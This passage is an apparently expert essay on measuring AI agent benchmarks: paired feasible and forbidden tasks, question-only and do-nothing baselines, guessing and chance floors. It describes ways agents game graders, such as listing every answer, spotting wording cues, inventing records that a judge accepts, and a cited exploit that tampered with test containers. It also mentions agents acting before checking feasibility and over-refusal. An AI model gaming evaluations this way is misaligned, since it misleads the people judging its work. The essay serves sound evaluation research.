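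*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in each pair differ in one respect, either the request, the data or the tools. The agent should carry out the request in one version but not in the other, because of a problem such as a missing detail, conflicting evidence or a tool that fails. Liu and colleagues report that always acting and always refusing each score 0%, and that acting at random scores at most 25%.

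The grader also fixes the flaw in τ-bench that lets an agent pass by doing nothing. On tasks that call for a change, it checks whether the agent used a tool that makes the change, and a language model then judges the agent's final message. In the version where the agent should make no change, it must leave the data alone and also explicitly refuse or ask for clarification, so an empty reply fails. The tool check catches the opposite fault, which Liu and colleagues found in several leading models, in which an agent cancels a flight, discovers that it can't rebook the passenger, and only then reports that the request was impossible.

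Liu and colleagues tested 17 models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50%. They also found that the ability to hold back was largely independent of the ability to complete tasks. If that holds more widely, a higher score on ordinary tasks does little to predict how an agent will handle forbidden ones.

*HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes HERA-Bench, a newer suite of 60 task pairs. GPT-6 Astra got both tasks right in 70% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the underlying rate is roughly 57% to 80%. A paired suite needs two runs for each result it counts, so a precise estimate takes more runs than it would with single tasks.

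Pair scores also run lower than ordinary pass rates. On HERA-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna in a basic setup completed 41 of the 60 feasible tasks and correctly declined 37 of the 60 impossible ones. It therefore passed 65% of all tasks, but it got both tasks right in only 29 of the 60 pairs, or 48.3%. Passing a pair is harder than passing a single task, and an agent can fail a pair because it lacks the skill to complete the feasible task, so the pair score is not simply the pass rate with lucky passes removed.

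### Leaving out the pairs an agent can't do

One way to avoid giving agents credit for being too weak to do harm is to score restraint only where the agent has shown that it can do the work. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety suite for coding agents, pairs each risky task with a harmless version and drops the pair if the agent fails the harmless one. An agent that refuses everything fails every harmless task, so it has no pairs left and gets no score.

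Liu and colleagues report a similar measure alongside their main one. It is how often the agent correctly holds back, counting only the pairs where it completed the permitted task. Both conditional measures can give a high score to an agent that refuses nearly everything. Suppose an agent refuses 90% of requests at random. It attempts about a tenth of the permitted tasks, and in the pairs where it completes them, it still refuses 90% of the forbidden ones. Its conditional score is 90%, while its pair score is at most 9%. A conditional score means little unless the benchmark also reports how many pairs were counted.

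### What twins cost, and how agents might spot them

Writing twins takes work. For τ-bench, 19 more airline tasks would be enough to pair each one that an agent can pass by doing nothing, but each new task would need a request that leads to exactly one correct database. Yao and colleagues met this requirement by drafting an instruction, running an agent on it, reading the transcript and revising, and they repeated the process until they saw no ambiguity left. They then ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected those that the agent rarely or never passed.

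Language models can do much of the work of writing pairs of feasible and blocked tasks. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) uses models to propose blocked versions of existing tasks, including retail tasks from τ²-bench, checks that each one runs and is blocked as intended, and scores the blocked and feasible versions separately. Liu and colleagues automated the whole process because writing varied pairs by hand was too expensive. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and judged between 94% and 98% of them well designed, so a few bad pairs probably remain. For HERA-Bench, Luo and colleagues generated the pairs automatically, then reviewed and revised them by hand.

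A twin can also be faulty in ways that a single task can't. If whoever writes it blocks the obvious way to complete a request but overlooks another, an agent that finds the second way will lose the point even though it completed the request. Luo and colleagues run a separate check for such routes before they accept a pair.

Agents might also learn to recognize the altered version. If blocked requests tend to contain an odd phrase, for instance, an agent could refuse whenever it sees that phrase and comply otherwise. It would then pass both halves of the pair without consulting the policy or the data. The 25% upper bound would no longer apply, because it covers only agents that ignore the content of the task.

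When the two versions of a task use different requests, it is hard to rule out that an agent tells them apart by the wording. In 166 of the 263 *AgentAbstain* pairs, the agent can find the reason to abstain in the request or the list of tools before looking anything up. This is often fair, since an agent should notice, for example, that a customer forgot to give a date. HERA-Bench avoids the problem by using the same request in both versions and changing only the environment, though an agent might still notice that a record looks artificially deleted. Luo and colleagues tried to make the altered environments realistic, but a pair score alone can't show whether they succeeded. Evaluators would have to read some of the transcripts to see what the agent found before it refused.

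## Guessing yes/no answers and short strings

If the grader rejects blank replies, an agent that does nothing can't pass a task that asks whether an order includes a gift card, but an agent that guesses without looking at the order may well pass. Its chances depend on what it knows beforehand: how many answers are possible, how often each is correct in the suite, what the question's wording reveals, and general knowledge about the world.

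### What each kind of information earns

A hypothetical suite for a customer-support agent has 100 yes/no questions and 100 questions whose answer is a count from 0 to 5. The answer to 70 of the yes/no questions is "no". The correct count is 0 for 40 questions, 1 for 30, 2 for 15, 3 for 8, 4 for 4 and 5 for 3. The grader requires an exact match.

| What the guesser knows | What it does | Yes/no | Counts |
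|---|---|---|---|
| The possible answers | Picks one at random | 50% | 17% |
| How often each answer is correct | Always gives the most common one | 70% | 40% |
| How the answers vary with the wording | Gives the most common answer for that wording | 80% | 55% |
| Also, facts that settle a tenth of the questions | Uses the facts, and goes by the wording elsewhere | 82% | 60% |

With *k* possible answers, a uniformly random guess is right 1/*k* of the time, however unevenly the correct answers are distributed. Always giving the most common answer scores that answer's share of the suite, which is at least 1/*k*. It also beats guessing each answer at random in proportion to how often it is correct, which would score 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% on the yes/no questions and 28% on the counts.

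How much a guesser gains from a question's wording depends on how the suite's author phrased the questions. Suppose 60 of 100 yes/no questions ask whether something has gone wrong, and the answer to 55 of these is "no". The other 40 ask whether a customer did something, and the answer to 25 of these is "yes". Answering "no" to the first type and "yes" to the second gets 55 + 25 = 80 right, while always answering "no" gets 55 + 15 = 70. If "no" were the more common answer to both types, knowing the type would not improve the score.

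For the counts, suppose 30 questions ask how many duplicate tickets an employee merged. Merging takes at least two tickets, so 0 and 1 drop out, and 2 is correct for 15 of the 30. On the other 70 questions, 0 is correct 40 times, which makes 55 in all. In general, a guesser that goes by wording earns

Σ P(*w*) × max P(*a* | *w*),

where *w* is a type of wording, the sum runs over all types, and the maximum is over the answers *a*.

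General knowledge works differently because it is enough to answer some questions outright. The last row of the table shows the scores if it answers a tenth of the questions and the rest are typical of the suite, which gives a yes/no score of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

Mohl and colleagues built an automated checker that rates exposure to guessing from 0 to 3, with a 10% pass rate from guessing separating minimal from moderate exposure. Every figure in the table is above 10%. The checker gives the top rating only when the transcript also shows the model guessing its way to the answer. The pass rate includes guesses based on the task's wording, so it can be high even when there are many possible answers.

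### Embodied question answering

Researchers measured this in 2018 on embodied question answering. In this task, an agent starts somewhere in a simulated house, moves around using only its own camera, and answers a question such as "What color is the car?" The dataset, EQA v1, has 8,985 questions and 72 different answers, so a random pick would be right about 1.4% of the time.

A question-only baseline is the score of a model that is given the task text but has no access to the environment or tools. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2018) compared three such models with two published agents, PACMAN and NMC. The simplest always gives the most common answer. Another finds the most similar question in the training data and gives that question's usual answer. The third is a small classifier that averages numerical representations of the question's words.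 The table shows accuracy on the test questions, with the agents starting 10, 30 or 50 steps from the object.

| Method | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 17.2% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Most similar training question | 48.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| Word-averaging classifier | 50.3% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| PACMAN | 50.2% | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| NMC | 53.6% | 46.2% | 44.3% |

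The classifier never sees the house, yet it lost only to NMC, and only when NMC started about a metre from the object.

Two features of the dataset explain this. All but 6 of the 933 test questions also appear in the training data, so a model could learn their usual answers. The usual answer was also right very often. The dataset's developers had tried to prevent that by removing questions with a normalised entropy below 0.5, where 1 means all the answers to a question are equally common and 0 means only one ever occurs. But a yes/no question could pass this threshold even if the answer were "no" 89% of the time.

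The classifier got about half of the colour and location questions right but only 9% of those about what is on, above, below or next to an object. These questions were rare in training, and their answers were more evenly spread.

The agents also seldom reached the object. *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (Wu, Jiang and Yang, 2019) reports an average distance of 11 metres from the 50-step starting points to the object, of which NMC covered 1.7 metres. Seeing the wrong room may have misled the agents, which would help explain why they did worse than a model that used only the question.

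Wu and colleagues proposed reporting progress towards the object alongside accuracy. A question-only model makes no progress, so this measure identifies it. But an agent can walk towards a car and still answer "grey" because cars in the dataset are usually grey. It can also answer correctly from far away, as PACMAN did in one of their examples.

A more direct test gives the model the views it would have had after navigating perfectly and measures how much they improve accuracy. Anand and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 56%, some six points above their best question-only result. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, ran a similar test on an expanded version of the data. The full model scored 64.0%, a model with only the question 48.8%, and a model with only the images 44.2%. Always giving the most common answer scored 19.8%. Adding images to the question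 raised accuracy by about 15 points, so comparing 64.0% with 19.8% would greatly overstate how much the model used them.

### A smaller answer space that was harder to guess

Thomason and colleagues also tested IQUAD V1, whose questions look much easier to guess. Two of its three question types are yes/no questions about whether an object is present or in a particular place. The third asks for a count from 0 to 3. The question-only model scored 41.7%, which is exactly chance (the average of 50%, 50% and 25%). The full model scored between 88% and 89% when it had a complete view of where everything was.

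Random guessing would score about 30 times as high on IQUAD as on EQA v1, yet the question-only models did better on EQA v1. The rooms in IQUAD were randomised, so the question gave no clue to the answer. EQA v1's 72 possible answers did little to prevent guessing because most questions had one likely answer.

The same paper is often cited on agents that navigate without vision, but that result is less secure. In the Room-to-Room task, an agent follows written directions through photographs of real homes. In homes not seen in training, an agent without vision reached the goal 22.1% of the time and the full agent 19.6%. Both had trained only on correct routes. When Thomason and colleagues let the agents follow their own choices in training, including mistakes, the full agent scored 21.8% and the one without vision 13.9%, so the earlier lead of the agent without vision depended on how both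 had trained. Picking a random direction and walking up to five steps scored 16.3%, which shows that the routes themselves were partly predictable.

### Questions about things that didn't happen

The embodied models learned to guess from thousands of training questions. A modern language model can guess without such training, based on how offices and laboratories usually work. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro questions about a simulated company, once with tools for searching the company's records and once with only the question.

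In 39 of the questions, the model has to say whether something happened, for example whether anyone wrote a report after a customer complaint. To justify a "no", an agent has to search the places where the report would be. The model scored 0.487 without tools and 0.359 with them.

Those scores correspond to 19 and 14 correct answers out of 39. Flynt describes the first as close to chance, which fits a question set balanced between things that happened and things that didn't. If the score depends only on the yes or no, always giving the more common correct answer would have beaten both runs, since it would be right on at least 20 questions.

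The gap of five questions is too small to show that searching did harm. Even in the clearest possible case, where the run without tools got the same 14 right plus five more, all five disagreements would favor the same run by chance one time in 16. The safer conclusion is that the search tools brought no visible benefit.

One transcript suggests why. The agent was asked whether a certain page had been created on 2 March. It searched, cited other documents and answered "no" without opening the page, which did exist. An agent that stops searching too early will tend to answer "no", and on a balanced set that can make it score below chance.

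Flynt counters lucky guesses by scoring the search as well as the answer, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on these questions. This greatly reduces what a lucky guess is worth, although the agent that never opened the page still got 0.273 for its search. To keep clues out of the wording, Flynt also withholds the answers from the model that phrases the questions and filters out any phrasing that contains an answer. Even so, on 27 questions about cause and effect, the run without tools scored 0.220 and the run with tools scored 0.063. Flynt attributes the first score largely to regularities in the phrasing.

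### BixBench and multiple choice

BixBench, published in 2025, tests agents on analysing real biological datasets. The same question can be open-ended, multiple choice, or multiple choice with an extra option for "insufficient information". The agent first analyses the data and writes an open answer, and a second model then turns that answer into a choice.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, report that their own agent scored 48.8% in the open format, 64.4% with multiple choice, and 55.1% with the extra option. Guessing could account for most of the difference between the first two. If the agent kept the 48.8% it had right and picked at random among four options for the rest, it would score 48.8 + 51.2/4 = 61.6%. Some of the rise may be deserved, though, because an agent that calculated 42.1% when the key was 42.5% might fail the open question and still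 recognise the right option.

Weidener and colleagues argue that the agent's gains come from sound analysis and not from the answer options. They point to one dataset on which it reproduced all six expected values, but six questions are too few to show what caused a difference of nearly 16 points. They do treat the open format as the closest to real research and the multiple-choice scores as secondary.

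In *CoRefine*, Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026) gave models 205 BixBench questions without the data or any analysis of it. They sampled 32 answers per question from Qwen3-32B and combined them by vote. With four options per question, the model scored 38.5%, or about 79 correct, compared with 25%, or about 51, expected by chance. Weidener and colleagues report that in the original tests, agents that had analysed the data scored 33% with GPT-4o and 40% with Claude. The comparison is rough, because Qwen3-32B is a newer model and the developers have since removed some questions. Still, a reader would want the same Claude model's score without the data before treating the 40% as evidence of data analysis.

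Adding "insufficient information" as an answer option cut Qwen3-32B's score to 3.4%, or 7 questions. Refusing was arguably the right response because the model had no data, though Jin and colleagues call it severe over-refusal. Their method for recovering answers removes the refusal option after the first round and tells the model to commit to an answer. It raised Qwen3-32B's score to 16.3%, and a smaller model, DeepSeek-8B, reached 23.4%. Neither score is better than random guessing among the four real options.

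Jin and colleagues set the chance level at 20% because this format has five options. But if "insufficient information" is never the correct answer, a guesser that knows this can choose among the other four and score 25% on average. Against that baseline, GPT-4o's 21% and Claude's 25% are no better than guessing.

### Knowledge or guessing?

A high question-only score may reflect real skill rather than guessing. For example, one BixBench question asks for the odds ratio linking a tuberculosis vaccine to severe COVID-19 in health workers. Someone who knew the medical literature might rule out some of the options without looking at the data.

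Whether a correct answer from memory should be treated like a lucky guess depends on what the task is for. BixBench is meant to test data analysis, and its developers intended its questions to be unanswerable from memory, so neither recall nor guessing shows the skill being tested. But the difference between recall and guessing matters a great deal to someone choosing a model to answer biology questions.

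Changing the data so that the same question has a different correct answer tests whether an agent's answer came from the environment. An agent that does the analysis will change its answer, while a model given only the question can't detect the change. If each question appears twice, with a different correct answer each time, the question-only model can't score above 50%, regardless of its background knowledge.

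Separating memory from guesswork takes a different experiment. For questions about real people, companies or studies, an evaluator can write matching questions about invented ones, with the same wording and the same mix of answers, and run the model on both sets without tools. Its score on the invented names comes from wording and answer frequencies, and any extra score on the real names comes from memory.

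An agent's answers may come from a memorised copy of the published answer key rather than from knowledge of the subject. New questions about the same real subjects help distinguish the two, because the memorised key doesn't contain their answers.

Evaluators can also withhold the options from multiple-choice questions. A model that didn't rely on the options can still give the correct answer, such as an odds ratio, while one that picked the most plausible option will usually fail. This doesn't work for yes/no questions, because the options are obvious.

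*BenchMarker* (2026) shows a model only the answer options, has it pick one, and then has it guess the question. A second model judges whether someone who could answer the guessed question could probably answer the real one. If so, the first model may have reconstructed the question and used what it knew. If it chose correctly but guessed an unrelated question, something about the options probably revealed the answer. This evidence is indirect, since a model can pick an option for one reason and think up a suitable question afterwards.

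Asking the model how sure it is seems less useful. Jin and colleagues found that their models were more confident when refusing than when answering correctly.

### Listing every answer

These guessers each give one answer, but substring matching lets a guesser give several at once. Listing every number from 0 to 5, the trick that always passed the ticket-counting task, would score 100% on the invented counts, and "yes or no" would do the same on the yes/no questions. Replies can also pass by accident. A plain substring grader would accept "I don't know" on all 70 questions whose key is "no", because "know" contains those letters.

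Under item O.b.2 of the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, substring matching should withstand an agent that systematically lists all possible answers. They tested τ-bench with an agent that outputs all the data in the database. It passed 20 of the 50 airline tasks (40%) and 11 of the 115 retail tasks (9.6%).

Most of those passes don't depend on the list. Reciting the database doesn't change it, so this agent should pass every task that a do-nothing agent passes, which is 19 airline tasks and about 7 retail ones. The list adds only the tasks in which the database should stay the same but the reply must contain a string from it, and there seem to be about one of those in airline and four in retail. The agent still fails any task that requires a change to the database, and any task whose required string must be calculated, such as a total that doesn't appear in the records.

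Under exact matching, the policy of listing several numbers always fails, because a list of six numbers isn't equal to any one of them. But "2 tickets" also fails when the key is "2", so the task has to state the format or the grader has to convert answers to a standard form first. Exact matching also can't apply to a whole conversation with a customer, so a benchmark like τ-bench would need a separate field for the final answer.

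A length limit stops a guesser from listing several answers if it is tight. When the limit allows *m* answers, a guesser can list the *m* most common ones and score their combined share. Ten characters are enough for "0 1 2 3 4", which covers 97% of the invented counts, while a one-character limit brings the guesser back to 40%. For yes/no questions, a three-character limit allows "yes" or "no" but not both.

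### Enlarging the answer space

That 40% remains even with exact matching. The obvious remedy is to ask for an answer with more possibilities, so the task could ask which of the five tickets mention a refund instead of how many. Five tickets can form 32 sets, so a random pick would be right about 3% of the time instead of 17%.

This does not stop an agent from earning points by always giving the most common answer. If no ticket mentions a refund in 40 of the 100 tasks, an agent that always answers "none" still scores 40%. The suite also needs cases whose answers vary, as in IQUAD, which randomises its rooms.

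Combining questions has the same limited benefit. If a task requires correct answers to three unrelated yes/no questions, a guesser passes 12.5% of the time when "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct. When 70% of the correct answers are "no", answering "no" three times passes 34% of the time.

Open-answer questions have the opposite weakness, because good work can be marked wrong. Weidener and colleagues describe a BixBench question that asks how many of a set of blood molecules differ between patients and healthy people before a statistical correction. The result depends on how the analyst filters the data, treats missing values and chooses a test, none of which the question specifies. Their agent usually failed this question but reliably solved related ones that named the correction to use. Another question refers to "all 5 trees" when the folder contains more than five. Guessing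 is unlikely to produce the right answer to either question, but even a careful analyst could get the first one wrong.

*BixBench3* (2026) enlarges the answer space much further. The agent receives the raw data from a published study and must do the whole analysis. The benchmark grades 138 outputs from 20 studies instead of short answers to separate questions. It also gives the agent guidance on methods from the original paper, so fewer sound analyses should fail because the agent chose a different filter or test from the original researchers.

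## Computing the chance floor of a task suite

Most suites mix several kinds of task. An agent that always answers "yes" may do well on yes-or-no questions, while one that does nothing does well on forbidden requests. To find out how much of a suite an agent could pass without attempting the tasks, an evaluator has to run several such policies over every task and compare their total scores.

### Definitions

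A policy's baseline is its mean expected score over all the tasks in the suite, under the suite's own grader. For a policy π and a suite of *n* tasks,

*b*(π) = (1/*n*) Σ E[*g*ᵢ(π)],

where *g*ᵢ(π) is the mark, from 0 to 1, that the grader gives the policy on task *i*. E stands for the expected value, the average over any randomness in the policy or the grader. A policy that tosses a coin on a yes/no question has an expected mark of 1/2, although any single run earns 0 or 1. If the suite gives some tasks or categories more weight, the baseline has to use the same weights.

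The chance floor is the highest baseline in a declared set of policies Π:

*F*(Π) = max *b*(π), for π in Π.

Adding a policy to the set can raise the floor but never lower it, so a floor means little unless the evaluator lists the policies.

### A suite of 100 tasks

Suppose a suite for an airline agent contains:

- 50 ordinary requests, such as changing a booking, each with one correct final database among a vast number of possible ones
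- 20 yes/no questions, of which 14 have the answer "yes"
- 10 questions with five possible answers, such as a customer's membership tier, where each answer is correct twice
- 20 forbidden requests, which look just like the ordinary ones but which the agent should refuse

The grader marks answers to questions by exact match and ordinary requests by comparing databases. On a forbidden request, it checks that the database hasn't changed and that the agent doesn't agree to the change in its final reply. An empty reply passes the second check, while "yes" fails.

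| Policy | Ordinary requests (50) | Yes/no (20) | Five answers (10) | Forbidden requests (20) | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reply "yes" | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14% |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20% |
| Always reply "no" | 0 | 6 | 0 | 20 | 26% |
| Switch by type, with a coin toss for yes/no | 0 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 32% |
| Switch by type, with "yes" for yes/no | 0 | 14 | 2 | 20 | 36% |

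"Yes" is the more common answer to the questions, but always replying "no" scores higher because "no" also counts as a refusal. An evaluator who tried only the most common answer and the do-nothing agent would have estimated the floor at 20%.

The last two policies check only what form each task's answer takes. The better one replies "yes" to every yes/no question, gives the same answer to every five-answer question, and does nothing on every request. It can't distinguish forbidden requests from ordinary ones, but doing nothing on all 70 passes the 20 forbidden ones and fails the 50 ordinary ones, so the total is 14 + 2 + 20 = 36.

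This type-switching policy matters more in practice than the constant replies, because a language model that has stopped working on a task will still usually answer a yes/no question with "yes" or "no" and a request with a refusal. It is unlikely to answer "yes" to a question about membership tiers.

No rule that looks only at a task's form can score above 36%, provided that no single change to the database would pass more than 20 of the 70 requests. Such a rule must give the same response to every task of one form, and this policy already gives each form its best response. An evaluator can therefore find the floor for all such rules without listing them, by grading every candidate response on every form and adding up the tasks that the best response to each form passes.

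The floor is lower than the share of tasks that at least one trivial policy passes. In this suite, 50 tasks would pass under at least one constant reply: all the yes/no questions, all the five-answer questions and all the forbidden requests. Identifying these tasks helps in deciding which ones to repair. But no single trivial policy earns 50%, because it would have to reply "yes" to some yes/no questions and "no" to others without knowing which answer is correct.

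### The procedure

1. List the answer types. Group the tasks by what the grader accepts, including "no change", "N/A" and any other marker of impossibility.
2. Write the policies. Include the do-nothing agent, each common constant answer and at least one policy that switches by type. If the grader searches for substrings, add one that lists every possible answer.
3. Run each policy through the real grader.
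4. Repeat the random policies, and any policy whose grader is itself random.
5. Report every baseline, not just the highest, with its interval and the version of the suite.

Counting tasks in the answer key can't replace the third step. In the invented suite, the key would show 20 forbidden requests but not that "no" passes them and "yes" doesn't. WebArena's key likewise didn't show that blank replies would pass, which was discovered only when someone ran a do-nothing agent.

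Repetition matters because one run of a random policy can be well off its expected score. The coin-tossing policy in the table has an expected score of 32% with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so a single run usually scores between 28% and 36%. The average of 100 runs is usually within about half a point of the expected score.

For a policy this simple, the evaluator can compute the expected score without sampling. Grading both "yes" and "no" on each of the 20 questions takes 40 gradings. Averaging the two marks for each question and adding the averages gives an expected total of exactly 10. The same method works whenever the policy chooses from a short list of answers with known probabilities and the grader always gives the same answer the same mark.

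Taking the highest of several noisy results as the floor biases it upward. If an evaluator wrote ten different coin-tossing policies, each with a true baseline of 32%, and ran each once, the best score would average about 35%, three points above the true floor. The evaluator can avoid this bias by picking the best policy from one batch of runs and measuring it on a fresh batch.

Fixed policies don't have this problem if the grader is an ordinary program. Zhu and colleagues give no error bars for their audit because, they write, re-running an experiment yields identical outputs. That is a good reason for τ-bench, where a do-nothing run always leaves the same database, but it is less convincing for WebArena, where a language model judges the blank replies and could judge the same reply differently in another run.

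An interval can also estimate how the policy would score on new tasks of the same sort, although the 36% is exact for these 100 tasks. Treating the 100 tasks as a random sample gives a 95% interval of about 27% to 46%. Much of that width comes from letting the mix of task types vary. If a new suite kept exactly 20 yes/no questions, 20 forbidden requests and so on, the policy's score would usually stay within about five points of 36%. The report should say which kind of interval it gives.

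### Which policies to admit

The floor depends on which agents are in the set. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, it is 38% with only the do-nothing agent and 40% with the database-reciting agent added.

The chance floor would be useless if it allowed every possible policy, because a policy that stores the right answer to each task scores 100% on any suite. Some policies that attack the grader can also score 100%. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that did so on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving a task. It worked because the official graders ran their tests in a container that the agent or its patch could modify, and relied on the output. Evaluators should report such tampering separately from the chance floor.

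A policy can use some information from the answer key without storing every answer, and the best policy in the table does this. It answers "yes" to every yes/no question, a choice made after seeing that 14 of the 20 answers were "yes", and it scores 36%. Someone choosing before seeing the answers might have picked "no" and scored 28%. The average of the two scores is 32%, the same as tossing a coin.

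Choosing after seeing the key inflates a baseline even when the key has no pattern at all. Suppose that a suite's author decided the answers to 20 yes/no questions by tossing a fair coin. The better of "always yes" and "always no" would still get 59% of them right on average, simply because one answer usually comes up more often than the other. If the policy may also choose separately for different types of wording, the figure climbs:

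| Groups that the policy treats separately | Questions per group | Average score on 20 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 59% |
| 10 | 2 | 75% |
| 20 | 1 | 100% |

With 20 groups, the policy simply lists the correct answer to every question. The scores in the other two rows also come partly from memorized answers, and none of these policies would score above 50% on new questions.

The invented suite's 14 out of 20 could have arisen by chance. Twenty flips of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. An agent that has never seen the key has no reason to favor "yes", so holding it to the 36% floor would be unfair.

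Whether a tuned policy is appropriate depends on the evaluator's purpose. For an audit of the suite, 36% is the right figure because it shows how much an agent could score by guessing. An evaluator judging a particular agent should compare it with policies that had the same information. If the agent saw only the task text, the right baseline is 32%. If its developers tuned it on a public set of similar questions with the same bias towards "yes", it may well have learned that bias, and 36% is the fair baseline. The simplest course is to publish both figures and label them.

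Tuning is cleaner when the suite has a separate development set. The evaluator picks the most common answers in that set and scores them on the test tasks, as researchers did with question-only models for embodied question answering. Without a development set, the evaluator can split the suite in half, tune on one half and score on the other.

Leaving out one task at a time and tuning on the rest can mislead on a small balanced suite, even though it seems to use the tasks more efficiently. Each of the five membership tiers is correct for two of the ten questions. If the evaluator leaves out a question whose answer is "gold", "gold" is correct for only one of the remaining questions, while every other tier is correct for two. A policy that picks the most common remaining answer is therefore always wrong and scores 0 out of 10, whereas blind guessing would average 2.

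### Partial credit

An agent that does nothing scores zero on an ordinary request if grading is pass/fail. With partial credit, it may score above zero on every task, because some points don't require a correct answer.

ComtradeBench is an extreme case. In its tasks, an agent must download trade records from a deliberately unreliable service, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the clean set with a description of it and a log of the run. Zhang and colleagues, who built the benchmark and also ran the τ-bench retail audit, found that its original judge awarded up to 100 points without comparing the submitted records with the true ones. The 30 points for correctness depended on whether the number of submitted lines matched the number the agent reported. The agent earned robustness points for writing in the log that a download had been retried, not for getting the records.

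They tested the judge with three prepared submissions:

| Submission | Original judge | Score against the true records |
|---|---|---|
| No records, with a tidy description and log | 0.648 | – |
| Invented records, with a matching description | 0.987 | 0 |
| The correct records | 0.987 | 1 |

An evaluator who tried only the empty submission would have reported a floor of 0.648, but the invented records raise it to 0.987, level with perfect work. Inventing them takes no more skill than sending an empty file, since the agent only has to make the description agree with the data. In another test, the correct records lost 0.398 when the description contradicted them, so the judge was in effect marking the description.

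The repaired version scores submissions by F₁, which combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of true records that the agent submitted. The score is zero if either share is zero, so invented records no longer earn credit. An empty submission contains no true records, so it should also score zero.

On the published ComtradeBench leaderboard, a script with no language model scored 96.8, while the top two models, Kimi and Claude, both scored 97.5. The script fetched and cleaned the records, so it wasn't a trivial policy and its score isn't a chance floor. Its high score instead points to a problem with the software around the models, which handled retries, paging and the removal of duplicates for them. A chance floor can't reveal that problem, so it is worth running both trivial policies and a plain script that does the task.

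Zhang and colleagues suggest another use for fixed policies. Before testing how well a model decides, for example, whether to retry a failed download or skip it, the evaluator runs one policy that always retries and another that always skips. If both policies get the same score, the suite can't measure how well a model makes that decision, no matter how many times the model runs.

### A benchmark that publishes its floor

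In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have agents take part in ten psychology experiments in a web browser, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving or playing repeated games against an opponent. They calculated a chance floor from the start, using a script with no language model that pressed a random valid key on every trial. The script completed each experiment ten times, and the ordinary scoring code gave the 100 sessions an average of 31.31 out of 100.

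The composite score gives 15% of its weight to completion, 35% to accuracy compared with human participants, and 50% to "signatures". A signature is a pattern that people reliably show in the experiment, such as better accuracy when more of the dots move together. Two experiments have no accuracy score, so their other two parts carry proportionally more weight. The published results for each experiment are enough to work out where the random script's points came from.

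| Part of the score | Random script's average mark (0 to 1) | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 1.000 | 16.6 |
| Accuracy | 0.159 | 4.5 |
| Signatures | 0.184 | 10.2 |
| Total | | 31.3 |

More than half of the chance floor is credit for finishing. A script that keeps pressing keys always finishes, and no model finished as often.

Fernandez and colleagues attribute the signature points to a few tests reaching statistical significance by chance, but the scoring rule probably matters more. A signature scores 1 if the effect is significant in the expected direction, and 0.5 if it is in that direction but not significant. When either direction is equally likely, random data will show the expected one about half the time, which alone gives an average of about 0.25. Results that are significant by chance would add very little. The actual average of 0.184 is lower because some patterns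 seldom arise by chance. In the experiment where players combine elements to discover new ones, the random script scored 0 for signatures.

A floor that includes completion makes weak results hard to interpret. Qwen3-VL-235B averaged 26.4 over all its sessions, below the random script. It often stopped before the experiment ended, so it lost completion points and left too little data to test for signatures. In the 41 sessions with enough data, it averaged 48.3, well above the random script. Comparing the parts of the score separately is more informative. Across the four main models, sessions with enough data averaged 0.490 for signatures against the script's 0.184, and 0.345 for accuracy against 0.159.

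The average floor of 31 also doesn't show how much the floor varies between experiments, from 23.9 on a memory test to 40.9 on the repeated games. Nor does it show that random choices beat all four models on an experiment where the player gathers rewards from a patch and decides when to move on. The random script scored 32.6 on that experiment, while the models scored between 24.9 and 30.2 because they almost never left a patch.

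After the first round of random runs, Fernandez and colleagues found four signatures that random key presses passed too easily, so they tightened two, replaced one and dropped one. In the current version, the random script passes any given signature in fewer than half of its sessions.

This floor covers only one policy, random key presses, and a fixed strategy might do better on some tasks. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the opponent copies the player's previous move, and the most profitable strategy is to cooperate in every round except the last. A script that always cooperates would come close to that without reading the screen. It would probably be more accurate than random key presses, although some signatures can't be tested when every answer is the same. The comparison with the models also isn't perfectly matched, because in the element-combining experiment the random script made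 80 attempts, while the models could make up to 200.

### How often benchmarks report a floor

Item R.13 of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist asks whether a benchmark "reports results of trivial agents (e.g., one that does nothing)". Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten widely used suites in 2025:

| Result on item R.13 | Suites |
|---|---|
| Credit | GAIA |
| No credit | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, τ-bench, WebArena, OSWorld |

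GAIA earned its credit for reporting the results of a search engine, which Zhu and colleagues write "can be considered a trivial agent". That is generous, because a search engine does look for the answer. Its score measures how many questions a simple search can answer, not how many an agent could pass by replying "yes" or nothing. On a strict reading, none of the ten suites reported results for a trivial policy.

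Developers were more willing to compare agents with people. Six of the ten suites received credit for a non-AI baseline, usually the performance of human experts. A human score shows how much an agent could still improve, but readers also need to know how much of the agent's score it could have got without doing the task.

Checklist item R.13 is a response to a failure. Zhu and colleagues name an existing benchmark as a good example for most items, but for R.13 they name only τ-bench, as a lesson learned.

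They also wrote an example report to show what would earn full marks, based on BIRD, a suite in which a model turns questions into database queries. It states that an agent that does nothing scores 0%, "confirming the rigor of our evaluation implementation". That score is worth publishing, but it shows only that BIRD gives no credit for doing nothing. A model that sends the same simple query every time might still match a few answers, and an evaluator would have to run that policy to find out. In the invented airline suite, an evaluator who tested only "always yes" would have found 14% and missed the other 22 points.

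### Do-nothing runs as an acceptance test

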